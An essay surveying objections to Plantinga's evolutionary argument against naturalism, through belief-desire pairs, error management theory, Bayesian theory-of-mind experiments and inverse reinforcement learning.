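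In the cockroach, the state that registers the puff of air also starts the legs. So if we made up a story in which the cockroach takes the toad for a friend and thinks that running is the way to greet it, the cockroach wouldn't have one state that could be the false belief and another that could be the odd desire.

Ruth Millikan explains the difference between beliefs and desires with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which a shopper can use to decide what to buy or to record what she has bought. If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag, but if a record doesn't match, the mistake is in the record. Desires work like shopping lists and beliefs like records. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) argues that some representations do both, describing how things are and directing what to do at the same time.

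A hen's food call brings her chicks to the food, and it works properly only if there is food where she is calling. Millikan assumes that the call moves the chicks directly, without their first forming a belief about where the food is, consulting their desire to eat, and working out what to do. A hen can mislead her chicks by calling where there is no food, but no chick could answer the call out of a desire to starve and a belief that grain is poisonous. Animals that respond this way therefore can't be examples of odd belief-desire pairs behind adaptive behavior.

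### What separates a belief from a desire

Sterelny thinks beliefs evolved from detection systems. He calls a state a decoupled representation if it tracks something in the world but doesn't have the function of producing any particular behavior. For example, a vervet monkey that recognizes an eagle may hide, get ready to fight or become more alert.

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that a range of responses is enough. The monkey might have one detector for nearby eagles and another for distant ones, each with its own response. Under his stricter test, the same representation must lead to different behavior when the animal wants different things. An animal that recognizes a fruit tree might rest in its shade when hot and climb it when hungry.

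Even this can mislead an observer, because the animal may respond to the shadow when it is hot and to the fruit when it is hungry, without using one representation of the tree for both. Frogs seem to work similarly. A frog uses different visual information to reach prey than to get around obstacles, and damage to its visual system can remove one ability and leave the other.

In a clearer case from Papineau, a rat has learned to press a lever for food when a bell rings. If it presses whenever it hears the bell, hungry or not, the sound alone triggers the movement. But if it presses only when it is hungry, and pulls a chain at the same sound when it is thirsty, its representation of the bell isn't tied to any one response, and what the rat does depends on what it wants.

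Paul's belief that the tiger is a friendly cat has to pass the same test. It should make him think of lying against the tiger to keep warm on a cold night, and try to coax it home when mice get into his grain. If he would never do anything of the kind, whatever he wanted, there is little reason to call his state a belief that the tiger is friendly. It would be more like the cockroach's detector, except that it responds to a tiger instead of a puff of air. If he would do these things, he does have the belief, and acting on it will probably kill him.

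So only a creature that can combine its beliefs with many different desires can have an odd pair, and this ability also leads it to use the false belief in situations where the odd desire doesn't compensate. The pair couldn't easily have evolved before this ability. As Millikan points out, a representation that only describes the world is useless to an animal until the animal can combine it with a goal and infer what to do.

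Odd belief-desire pairs are still possible. Paul might be disposed to lie down against tigers when cold, but happen never to be cold near one. His belief would then be harmless only because he rarely used it.

Odd desires also require a fairly sophisticated creature. According to Spurrett, Sterelny distinguishes preferences, which represent a goal in the outside world, from drives such as thirst, which signal that something in the body needs correcting. A drive like thirst is not a wish to win a race or to find a hungrier tiger. Sterelny thinks drives can explain so much behavior that only hominids, and maybe a few other species, have preferences. Spurrett finds Sterelny's reasons insufficient. Paul is a hominid, so he can have preferences on either view, but Plantinga can't assume that our ancestors could have odd desires throughout the long history in which our perception and memory evolved.

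### The state that sends people south

In a 2010 draft, Law imagined a thirsty man whose only water is five miles to the south. *Naturalism, Evolution, and True Belief* (Law 2012) develops this example into an argument that the concept of belief limits which contents a state can have, given the behavior it causes.

He illustrates the idea with a points system. A belief state has a given content if its properties earn at least 30 points toward it. Some of these properties consist in causing a certain behavior in a certain situation, and others have nothing to do with behavior.

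| Property of the state | Points toward content 1 | Points toward content 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: causes behavior 1 in situation 1 | +20 | −12 |
| B: not about behavior | +15 | 0 |
| C: causes behavior 2 in situation 2 | +20 | 0 |
| D: causes behavior 3 in situation 3 | −12 | +20 |
| E: not about behavior | 0 | +15 |
| F: causes behavior 4 in situation 4 | 0 | +20 |

A state with properties A and B gets 35 points toward content 1 and loses 12 toward content 2, so it has content 1. If it also had D, E and F, its score for content 1 would fall to 23 and its score for content 2 would rise to 43, so it would have content 2. No single property determines the content. But if behaviors 1 and 2 help a creature survive and behaviors 3 and 4 harm it, natural selection will tend to favor states with content 1.

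Law thinks real beliefs work in a similar but more complicated way. If the thirsty man's brain state typically makes people who want water go five miles south, this counts heavily in favor of the state being the belief that there is water there. It counts against the state being the belief that the water is to the north, and gives no reason to think it is the belief that Paris is the capital of Bolivia. If the man has no concept of miles or south, he may believe only that there is water *that way*, which is also true. A man whose brain state sent him north would probably have a false belief and would die of thirst.

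The argument doesn't require content to cause anything. Suppose a woman tries a box of old keys in her front door and keeps the ones that turn. They turn because of their shape, not because they are front-door keys, but she still ends up with front-door keys, because any key that opens the front door is a front-door key. In the same way, selection could favor true beliefs just by favoring brain states that send thirsty people to water. Law put the paper online as *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, a title that reflects how much he thinks follows from this.

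Law's argument would affect Plantinga's calculation. Suppose it raised the probability of reliable faculties from 0.2 to 0.8 in the case where content has no influence on behavior. If Plantinga's other figures stayed the same, the overall probability would rise from 0.41 to 0.83.

Law's claim is more cautious than his title. He calls the constraints a suggestion, and grants that Plantinga might show such constraints are unlikely to exist if naturalism is true. He doesn't think behavior alone defines a belief, and he says someone who thinks beliefs are states of an immaterial soul could accept the constraints too.

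His example still assumes the desire for water, but one can extend the argument by saying that a state is a desire for water only if it tends to make people drink and fades once they have drunk. An observer would then have to judge the belief and the desire together, by what each does when combined with other beliefs and desires. This would count against many odd belief-desire pairs, but relabeled Paul would still match an ordinary man in everything he did.

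### Swapped labels

Boudry and Vlerick object that Plantinga treats the content of a belief as a label that could go on any brain state. They imagine him switching the labels on the 3 and 4 keys of an old-fashioned calculator and saying that it works just as well now that the keys have different meanings. But the meanings haven't changed, since the key once labeled 3 still sends the signal for three. Anyone who trusts the new labels will soon notice the switch, because pressing the key marked 4, then plus, then 1 gives 4.

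A more thorough prankster could also swap the digits 3 and 4 on the screen. The same three keys would then produce a 3. A child who learned to count and add with these digits would never get a sum wrong, because she would be using "4" for three and "3" for four.

Relabeled Paul is in the child's position. He "pets" tigers by getting away from them and is relieved when he succeeds. He builds a fence so that his family can "pet" tigers all night, and he teaches his daughter to "pet" wolves by climbing trees. His perceptions don't connect the idea with petting either, since he thinks he is touching a tiger only when he is alone. If neither the causes nor the effects of the belief have any special connection with petting, only the storyteller's choice of word seems to make it a belief about petting. It is more natural to say that Paul correctly believes that running away gets him away from tigers.

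The proof that relabeling preserves an agent's choices is still correct. It shows that the sums are the same once someone has assigned the outcomes to Paul's beliefs and desires, but it doesn't show what would make that assignment right. A philosopher could insist that a belief's content is independent of all its causes and effects. She would then have to admit that all her neighbors' beliefs and desires might be relabeled, and that she could never find this out from anything they said or did.

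In a note, Boudry and Vlerick mention a possible exception to Law's argument, an agent whose internal compass is exactly reversed. He thinks the water is to the north and reaches it by walking south. If he is the only one like this, he is mistaken, and he will miss a friend who has arranged to meet him north of the camp. If his whole tribe has used "north" this way for generations, and says that the midday sun in Europe stands in the north, then "north" is their word for south.

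### Plantinga's answer about the brain

Plantinga's answer to reductive materialists, who hold that having a certain content just is having certain neural properties, seems to avoid these difficulties. He holds that these properties will be "equally adaptive" whether the content is true or false, because they affect behavior in the same way in either case. In *Against “Sensible” Naturalism* (2007), an essay for the Internet Infidels website, he grants that a belief may cause adaptive behavior by virtue of its content, but denies that it does so by virtue of that content's being true.

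He is right about behavior. If an early human believes there is a bear in a cave, his brain state keeps him out whether or not the bear is still there. But as Boudry and Vlerick point out, the benefit of staying out depends on whether the bear is there.

| What he believes and does | If there is a bear | If there is no bear |
|---|---|---|
| He believes there is a bear and stays out | He lives | He goes without a dry shelter |
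| He believes there is no bear and goes in | The bear may kill him | He gets a dry shelter |

If he wants to live and to stay dry, the true belief gives the better result in both columns. The same neural properties cause the same behavior across each row, but they aren't equally adaptive.

Plantinga might mean instead that the same brain state, in front of the same bear, could have had a different content, such as that the cave is empty. The man would then save himself with a false belief. But this again changes the content assigned to the state, and a state that keeps people out of caves when they want shelter and want to live is a poor candidate for the belief that the cave is empty. Boudry and Vlerick accuse Plantinga of alternating between changing a belief's truth and changing its content, so that a link always seems to be missing.

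Plantinga considers the objection that a belief probably helped a creature's ancestors because it was true. He answers that the proper explanation is that the belief's neural properties caused adaptive behavior. That explains why the ancestors stayed out of the cave, but not why staying out was adaptive. To explain that, we have to mention the bear, which amounts to saying that their belief was true.

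So adaptiveness isn't neutral between true and false belief in this case, and Plantinga's even chance doesn't follow. He could restore it by giving the man a wish to meet bears, which would reverse what each belief led him to do. His argument about the brain needs either odd desires, which it seemed to avoid, or belief contents unconnected to behavior, or a mistake that never affects what the believer does, like the tribesman's about creatures.

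### The errors that remain

McNabb answers Law by changing the story of the thirsty man. In his version, a nomad believes that a jealous demigod cursed all living things to have their mouths shrivel up, and that a kinder demigod made a magic potion flow out of the ground. The nomad walks to the water and drinks. Law's constraints can hardly rule out these beliefs, because a man who held them would go to the same place as anyone else.

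But the nomad has to be right about where the potion is. McNabb suggests that he might believe only that the *magic potion* is over there, and never form the simpler belief that *something* is over there. This is hard to accept for a creature that can use its beliefs for many purposes. If the nomad waits by the spring to hunt the animals that drink there, and keeps his children from falling in, he is using the location whether or not he thinks about magic. McNabb also offers to concede such beliefs and limit the argument to metaphysical ones, where behavior does much less to determine what someone believes.

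Creatures can still make ordinary mistakes, too. Petting Paul strokes goats and dogs with his hand, so he has the idea of petting and can apply it wrongly to tigers. Stroking goats makes his belief a belief about petting, even if that belief is unsafe to act on.

Even a theory that ties content closely to survival leaves room for a lot of error. On Millikan's theory, the function of belief-forming mechanisms is to produce true beliefs, but a mechanism can last without performing its function most of the time. The eyeblink reflex may go off many times without need for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Likewise, a mechanism for spotting predators could be right only one time in ten and still be worth having, whereas Plantinga requires three true beliefs in four.

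Hugo thinks the tiger is probably tame but dreads what will happen if it isn't. His case is harder to dismiss than relabeled Paul's because he means what everyone else means by "tame" and "hungry", so we can't say that his beliefs are ordinary ones under different names. Yet he makes every choice that Paul makes. If he really is more confident than Paul that the tiger is tame, some of the evidence for this must come from something other than his choices, perhaps from how surprised he is when the tiger attacks.

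## From possible pairs to probable ones

Even if creatures like us could have very many odd belief-desire pairs that would lead to any given useful act, their survival may still be evidence about whether their beliefs are true. Plantinga writes that our survival doesn't guarantee "or even suggest" that our beliefs are mostly true, because our behavior could be adaptive while our beliefs were mostly false. In *In Defense of Sensible Naturalism*, Draper (2007) agrees that this possibility rules out a guarantee but objects to "or even suggest", because survival could still be strong evidence of true belief. Similarly, a wet sidewalk is evidence of rain even though a hose could have wet it.

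### Counting beliefs

Plantinga says that for every true adaptive belief, one can easily think of a false one, but one can just as easily think of more true ones. If the tiger will kill Paul within a minute unless he runs, it will also kill him within two minutes unless he runs, within three, and so on. Any of these beliefs would make Paul run if he wants to live. The false beliefs are endless too, since Paul could think the right distance for petting a tiger is one mile, two miles, three miles, and so on.

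If the lists of true and false beliefs are both infinite, the proportion of true beliefs depends on the order in which one counts them. Alternating between the lists gives one half, while counting nine false beliefs after each true one gives one tenth. Either count can continue forever because neither list runs out.

Shorter lists have a different problem, because the proportion depends on what counts as one belief.

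| Beliefs Paul might have about the tiger | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is dangerous; it is harmless | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| It is dangerous; it is a friendly cat; it is an illusion; it is a starting signal | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Its teeth are dangerous; its claws are dangerous; its weight is dangerous; it is harmless | 3 | 1 | 75% |

Turning any of these shares into a probability requires something like the Principle of Indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favor one. Fitelson and Sober say that nobody has stated a consistent version of this principle. They were objecting to Plantinga's claim that naturalism and traditional theism have comparable probabilities before we look at the evidence, but the table shows the same difficulty with beliefs about tigers.

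Draper instead counts how many false beliefs would keep a person alive. He imagines finding an alligator in his bathtub. He might survive by believing that it is a beautiful mermaid and that mermaids are dangerous. But he probably wouldn't survive if he thought the tub was empty, the alligator was gentle, or he could easily overpower it. Since most false beliefs would get him bitten, he takes his survival as evidence that his beliefs were true.

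This is still a count, so a critic could ask Draper how he divides up the false beliefs. It also assumes that he wants to avoid being bitten, and Plantinga's examples vary the desire as well. To see how much depends on desires, suppose Paul believes either that running takes him away from tigers, which is true, or that it takes him to them. He also wants either to be away from tigers or to be near them. Let t be the probability that he has the true belief, and d the probability that he has the ordinary desire. If the two are independent, then:

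P(true belief | he runs) = t × d / (t × d + (1 − t) × (1 − d))

If t is one half, the probability that Paul's belief is true, given that he runs, is d. If odd desires are as common as ordinary ones, that probability stays at 0.5. If 95 percent of creatures have the ordinary desire, his running raises it to 0.95. Plantinga therefore needs both odd desires and false beliefs to be common. Law's hominids are evidence against odd desires being common, because an odd desire that led them to act well in one decision usually led them to act badly in the next.

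### What selection had to work with

Fitelson and Sober point out that whether a trait evolves depends on its availability as well as its fitness. A zebra with a machine gun would presumably deal with lions better than one that runs away, but no ancestral zebra was born with a machine gun, so selection could not favor that defense. Plantinga would likewise have to show that adaptive systems of false belief actually occurred among the ancestors in question, and Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think that anyone could show this.

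Even if unreliable mechanisms arose nearly as often as reliable ones, small differences in fitness could later make one type far more common than the other. Suppose that two types start out in equal numbers, that offspring always inherit their parent's type, and that the reliable type leaves 1 percent more offspring in each generation. After 1,000 generations it will outnumber the other by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, or about 21,000 to 1. But accuracy could also require more brain tissue, and if the extra tissue reduced fitness more than the accuracy increased it, the unreliable type would come to predominate in the same way.

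Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, therefore asks Plantinga for an optimality model, which biologists use to work out which available strategy would leave the most offspring. Such a model might compare mechanisms that are right 90 percent of the time, half the time and less than half the time, and include how much energy each uses. Marques Segundo compares this to a soccer team choosing a goalkeeper. A team with an excellent defense might sensibly settle for a mediocre one. But the fact that a team could win with a bad goalkeeper is no reason to predict that it will hire one, and Plantinga gives no payoffs that would support a similar prediction about unreliable mechanisms.

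Plantinga's critics haven't worked out the payoffs in detail either. Fitelson and Sober conclude only that if beliefs and actions are causally connected, it takes a more detailed argument than Plantinga's to show that reliable mechanisms are unlikely to evolve.

Such an argument would have to describe a mechanism that meets Ramsey's three conditions: it could have evolved, it produces mostly false beliefs, and it is adaptive. If his desires are fixed, Law's counter-inductive hominid starves, so the mechanism isn't adaptive. If his desires switch at the right moments, he eats well, but it is hard to see how he could have evolved. It is also hard to see how Plantinga's tribe, whose members can think only about "creatures", could have evolved.

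Law's objection to scrambled perception explains why the first condition is so demanding. An animal that sees fruit in the wrong place but has ordinary desires will miss it when it reaches, and so will one that sees accurately but has desires suited to scrambled vision. The two changes are therefore useful only together. If each occurred independently in one birth in 100,000, both would occur in one birth in ten billion. Even then, the animal would only behave as well as its parents did, and it would need more machinery to do so.

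The order in which traits evolve also matters, because what a species evolves early on limits what will work for it later. Boudry and Vlerick call this adaptive path dependency. They expect a species that has come to depend on beliefs to have ones that are at least approximately true in the situations that matter for its survival. Plantinga himself accepts that simple animals have indicators that track their surroundings. If beliefs evolved from these indicators, accurate information was available from the start, and any mechanism that turned it into falsehoods would have evolved later.

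### A thousand beliefs from one mechanism

Plantinga calculates that the chance of at least three quarters of 1,000 beliefs being true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸. His calculation assumes that each belief has an even chance of being true, independently of the others. Such independence would be very strange if one mechanism produced all the beliefs. Under that assumption, a man whose first 999 perceptions had all been correct would still have only an even chance of being right about the next one.

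Suppose instead that we know nothing about how reliable a creature's mechanism is, and treat every level from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Any one belief still has a one-half chance of being true, but the number of true beliefs among 1,000 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000. Of these 1,001 possibilities, 251 are at least 750, so the chance that at least three quarters of the beliefs are true is about 0.25. This figure and Plantinga's both start from an even chance for each belief. Both also rely on the Principle of Indifference, so 0.25 isn't a serious estimate.

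Giving each belief an even chance of being true only loosely limits the probability that the faculties are reliable. However the beliefs are related, on average half of them will be true. If q is the probability that at least three quarters are true, then q × 3/4 can't be more than 1/2, so q can't be more than 2/3, but it could be anything from zero to that limit. This limit still helps Plantinga somewhat, because someone who gives each belief only an even chance can't consistently call reliable faculties very probable.

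Marques Segundo questions the even chance. He imagines an employer who hires John, an inexperienced watchman, to detect criminals. The employer knows nothing about John's record, so he gives each of John's reports a one-half chance of being correct. He multiplies these chances, finds that a long series of correct reports is very improbable, and fires John as unreliable. Plantinga requires only that three quarters of the beliefs be true, but he too treats ignorance about a mechanism as evidence that it is unreliable.

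Marques Segundo also distinguishes the probability that there is a tiger from the probability that there is one given that Paul believes so. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(tiger | belief) = P(belief | tiger) × P(tiger) / P(belief)

Suppose there is a tiger half the time. Given Paul's belief, the probability of a tiger is still one half only if he is just as likely to form the belief when there is no tiger as when there is one. His eyes would then be useless for detecting tigers. Marques Segundo concludes that Plantinga assumes the faculties are unreliable in order to prove that they are.

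Plantinga could defend the even chance by saying that he applies it to the case where a belief's truth makes no difference to whether it is adaptive. But beliefs and useful behavior can go together even if neither causes the other. Fitelson and Sober give the example of anemia and resistance to malaria, which are correlated in some human populations because the same gene causes both. A tiger could likewise cause Paul both to run and to believe that there is a tiger. Whether it would do so depends on how brains produce beliefs, which we can't learn from the even chance.

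### When false alarms pay

Selection can favor mechanisms that are usually wrong. Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, describes a jumpy mouse that takes anything approaching it for a cat, including the shadow of a plane. A calmer mouse waits until it can smell the cat and see its whiskers. It is right more often, but it may die the first time it meets a cat without whiskers. Philosophers call this the "better safe than sorry" argument.

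"Reliable" can mean two things here. The jumpy mouse almost always believes there is a cat when there is one, which Nanay, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, calls Jamesian reliability. The mouse lacks what he calls Cartesian reliability, because when it believes there is a cat, there usually isn't. Plantinga's standard of three true beliefs for every false one concerns Cartesian reliability. If the mouse's alarms are beliefs, its cat detector meets all three of Ramsey's conditions.

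The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss developed this idea into error management theory in 2000. They argued that when one kind of mistake has regularly been more harmful than the opposite kind, selection will favor a bias toward the less harmful one. One of their examples was that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them, because an ancestral man would have lost more offspring by missing an opportunity than by being rejected. Similarly, people judge an approaching sound to be closer than a receding one at the same distance, which gives them more time to react. People might have learned some of these biases rather than inherited them.

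The philosopher Christopher Stephens, who named the better-safe-than-sorry argument in 2001, modeled how belief-forming and desire-forming mechanisms contribute to fitness. He concluded that selection favors reliable belief formation in a broad range of circumstances, but not all. An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that beliefs and desires have separate functions.

Suppose Paul hears a rustle by a berry patch, where a tiger causes one rustle in ten. He has to decide whether to run now, and later whether to give up the patch.

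| Decision | Payoff if it was a tiger (probability 0.1) | Payoff if it wasn't (probability 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Run | −1 | −1 |
| Stay | −100 | 0 |
| Give up the patch | −3 | −3 |
| Keep using the patch | −20 | 0 |

A jumpy man believes every rustle is a tiger. A careful man recognizes nine out of ten tigers and mistakes one in twenty harmless rustles for a tiger. Both run and give up the patch only when they believe there is a tiger. A third man forms the same beliefs as the careful man but runs from every rustle anyway, because he knows he could be wrong and dreads being mauled.

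| | Jumpy man | Careful man | Careful man who always runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beliefs that are true | 10% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Average payoff from running or staying | −1 | −1.135 | −1 |
| Average payoff from the decision about the patch | −3 | −0.605 | −0.605 |
| Total | −4 | −1.74 | −1.605 |

If running were the only decision, the jumpy man would do better than the careful man, even though nine in ten of his beliefs are false. But he uses the same beliefs to decide about the patch, so he keeps giving up good berries needlessly. The third man does best because he acts cautiously without being wrong about what is there.

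An observer who sees someone run from a rustle can't tell whether the runner believes there is a tiger or is just being careful, which complicates any claim that error management produces false beliefs. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett look for false beliefs that selection favored because they are useful in themselves. They therefore exclude cautious ways of acting that don't require a false belief, along with lucky accidents and by-products of useful mechanisms. They attribute delusions to breakdowns in the system that forms beliefs, and other mistakes to its ordinary limitations, such as incomplete information.

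McKay and Dennett accept only one of the candidates they examine, positive illusions, which are overly favorable beliefs about oneself and one's prospects. For example, a sick man who overestimates his chances may keep trying when a man with a more accurate estimate would give up. McKay and Dennett think survival and truth usually go together, and Boudry and Vlerick quote their statement that "the exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances".

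Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, later found another way false beliefs can be advantageous. One frog can think only "that's a fly or a pellet", and it eats whatever prompts this thought. It is never wrong, but it eats every pellet. Another frog can think "that's a fly" or "that's a pellet", often confuses the two, and eats only what it takes for a fly. In one example, five eighths of the things a frog meets are pellets and one eighth are flies. Eating a pellet has a payoff of −80, and eating a fly has a payoff of 2. The first frog's average payoff is then −49.75. If the second frog is wrong about flies and pellets 60 percent of the time, its average payoff is −29.9, because it leaves some pellets uneaten.

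The second frog does better because it can make a distinction that the first frog can't, and it would do even better if it made fewer mistakes. With these payoffs, a frog that ate neither flies nor pellets would beat both, so the result also depends on which kinds of frog are available.

These cases all differ in structure from Paul's. The jumpy man wants to live and thinks tigers are dangerous, and his false alarms help him only because he has that ordinary desire. If he wanted to pet tigers, he would walk toward every rustle. His errors are also limited to one subject, and anyone who knew how much harm each kind of error does could predict that he would see too many tigers rather than too few. Paul's false belief, by contrast, would be dangerous without a strange desire or a second mistake to make up for it.

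The jumpy mouse also has to be right about a great deal. It can mistake a shadow for a cat, but if it is wrong about where its hole is, running won't save it. Nanay argues that selection does favor correct representations when they directly guide an action, such as those of an apple's location, size and weight. He gives up the general claim that selection favors correct representations, because a creature often has to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed dangers.

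### Evidence from actual people

Much of the evidence about adaptive misbelief comes from humans, and Fábiková warns that using human evidence against Plantinga assumes that human evolution was unguided, which he denies. McKay and Dennett's favorable conclusion therefore carries less weight against him than it would in ordinary psychology.

The berry patch example doesn't have this problem, because it would apply equally well to the creatures on Plantinga's imaginary planet, provided that tigers and hunger were harmful there. Neither side has realistic figures for how a whole way of forming beliefs affects fitness, so Plantinga can still say that nobody knows the exact probability of reliable faculties on this branch. But we can know that a die is loaded in favor of sixes without knowing by how much. Draper thinks the probability is high when the content of beliefs affects behavior, because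 mechanisms that don't track the truth are very unlikely to keep promoting survival in varied and changing surroundings.

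## Recovering beliefs and desires together from observed behavior

An observer who sees a man run from a tiger has to work out what he believes and wants from his behavior, since she can't check how his mind evolved. People make inferences like this every day without much trouble.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, a student who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may want a book and wrongly believe that the library is open. He may be almost certain that it is closed but need the book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and have come to use the night drop box. These explanations are all less strange than Plantinga's, but each accounts for the same walk to the library.

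### The food-truck experiments

To find out how people choose among such explanations, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a hungry student on a campus. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots. From his office, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. The participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. Although the Mexican truck never appeared, they judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find that truck there.

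The researchers compared these ratings with the output of a computer model. The model assumes that the student notices whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' theorem and usually takes the most worthwhile route, with each step costing him something. For every combination of initial beliefs b and truck values r, it calculates how likely such a student would be to walk the observed path. It then weights the result by how plausible the combination was beforehand:

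P(b, r | path) ∝ P(path | b, r) × P(b, r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, which Baker and colleagues spread roughly evenly over the beliefs and desires the model allows.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) later reported a fuller analysis, probably of the same ratings, since the number of participants and scenarios is the same. It compared the full model with two simplified versions and with a rule that uses only cues from the student's movement. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's output rose and fell exactly in line with people's ratings.

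| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student already knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving out false beliefs made the model worse at matching both people's desire ratings and their belief ratings. A model in which the student knows everything can't explain why he would walk past one truck to look for another that isn't there. The movement rule matched belief ratings as well as the full model did, which weakens the case that people must reason about the student's mind to make those ratings. But the rule required fitting ten separate weights, and most of its outputs fell into two clusters.

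The good fit doesn't show that the participants were right. The student was a marker on a screen, so there was no fact about what he believed. The 2017 paper acknowledges that people may expect others to act rationally even in situations where they don't.

### What the prior settles

The student's path leaves a lot open, and the model's assumptions fill the gap. In the 2011 version, each step costs 1, and each truck is worth between −20 and 100 to the student. Suppose the Korean truck is worth 40, he doesn't care about the Lebanese one, and looking behind the building adds 20 steps to his walk. If M is the value of the Mexican truck and p is his probability that it is there, he will look when:

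p × (M − 40) > 20

Because M can't be more than 100, p must be greater than one third. If the model allowed M to be 1,040, p could be just over 0.02. The student's behavior is consistent with his loving Mexican food and having almost no hope of finding it. The model excludes that combination only because it limits how strong a desire can be.

Watching him on other days could also help separate his beliefs from his desires. Suppose he will walk 50 extra steps to a Mexican truck he can plainly see, but not 70. Then M − 40 is between 50 and 70, so on the day he looked behind the building, p was greater than 20/70, or about 0.29. This method works because we know what he believes on the days he can see the truck, and because a step is equally bad for him whatever is behind the building. Hugo's case doesn't meet the second condition, because running is worse for him when the tiger is hungry.

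In the model, every student knows where his steps lead, so it cannot represent a student who wants to avoid the Korean truck and thinks that walking up to it will accomplish that. In five of the 78 scenarios, the student took a needlessly long route that no combination of belief and desire in the model could justify. These scenarios accounted for most of the model's largest errors in the 2011 analysis, and the 2017 analysis left them out.

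In another experiment in the 2017 paper, 176 participants had to work out what the student had seen, knowing that he liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A or B might be closed. In one scenario, he sees the north spot, goes to look at the west one, then returns north to eat without checking the east. Participants concluded that B was in the north, A was in the west but closed, and C was in the east. If he had found C in the west, he would have gone on to look for A. Participants could work out what he saw only because they already knew what he wanted. Across 19 scenarios, the model's correlation with their ratings was 0.91.

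In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) use the same approach to explain how people talk about one another's beliefs. They model an observer who looks for a set of goals, beliefs and plans that fit together and explain another person's actions.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they try to infer people's desires from records of their behavior. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and a program learns behavior that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from observed behavior to a reward function that would explain it.

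The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in them, and the dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A state includes things the agent can change, such as his location. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and a discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

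In one of the first papers on the problem, published in 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognized that many reward functions fit the same behavior. If every outcome has the same reward, for example, every policy is equally good, so this reward function fits whatever the agent does. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the constant reward but adds no evidence about the agent.

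Less trivial alternatives also exist. Suppose Paul can walk from a clearing to a river, and from there either on to a cave or back to the clearing. He can't stay at the river overnight. Perhaps he cares only about reaching the cave, or perhaps he also enjoys reaching the river, gets less from the cave, and hates turning back.

| Trip | Total if only the cave matters | Total if the river matters too |
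|---|---|---|
| Clearing, river, cave | 0 + 10 = 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Clearing, river, clearing | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

The general form of this change is called potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), then adjusts the reward for going from s to s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, γ is 1, and Φ is 4 at the river and 0 elsewhere. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way if and only if a combination of three changes turns one into the other. The changes are potential shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and moving reward among the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

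These changes are mild compared with Plantinga's. They may misdescribe what Paul enjoys along the way, but in that environment they never rank a worse policy above a better one. The changes are mild because the method has already fixed his beliefs. As Steinhardt and Evans explain, inverse reinforcement learning normally takes the dynamics as given and assumes that the agent's policy is optimal for them, apart from some noise. Economists make a similar assumption when they suppose that people's expectations are correct.

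### The closed noodle shop

If that assumption is wrong, the method can recover the wrong desire. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes she knew it was closed can't infer that she wanted a drink there, so it may infer that she likes walking.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give a more detailed example in which a woman called Beth takes a long route through town to a vegetarian cafe instead of a shorter one past a donut store. The town's noodle shop is closed. If Beth knew this, a good explanation is that she took the long way to avoid being tempted by donuts. If she thought it was open, she may have set out for noodles and settled for the cafe when she found the shop closed. In that case, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed would not infer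 that noodles are her favorite food.

Evans and colleagues' model allows for both possibilities. If Beth was confident that the noodle shop was open, her route is most likely when she likes noodles a lot. If she wasn't, her route provides no evidence about how much she likes them. The model therefore can't infer a single preference from her route, only which preferences go with which beliefs. When the researchers asked 40 people to explain a route like Beth's, mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common explanations than avoiding temptation.

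People can also choose badly when their beliefs are correct. Evans and colleagues include hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures the person's impatience. If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. But $110 in 31 days is worth about 3.44, more than the 3.23 for $100 in 30 days. Such a person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the smaller one when the day comes.

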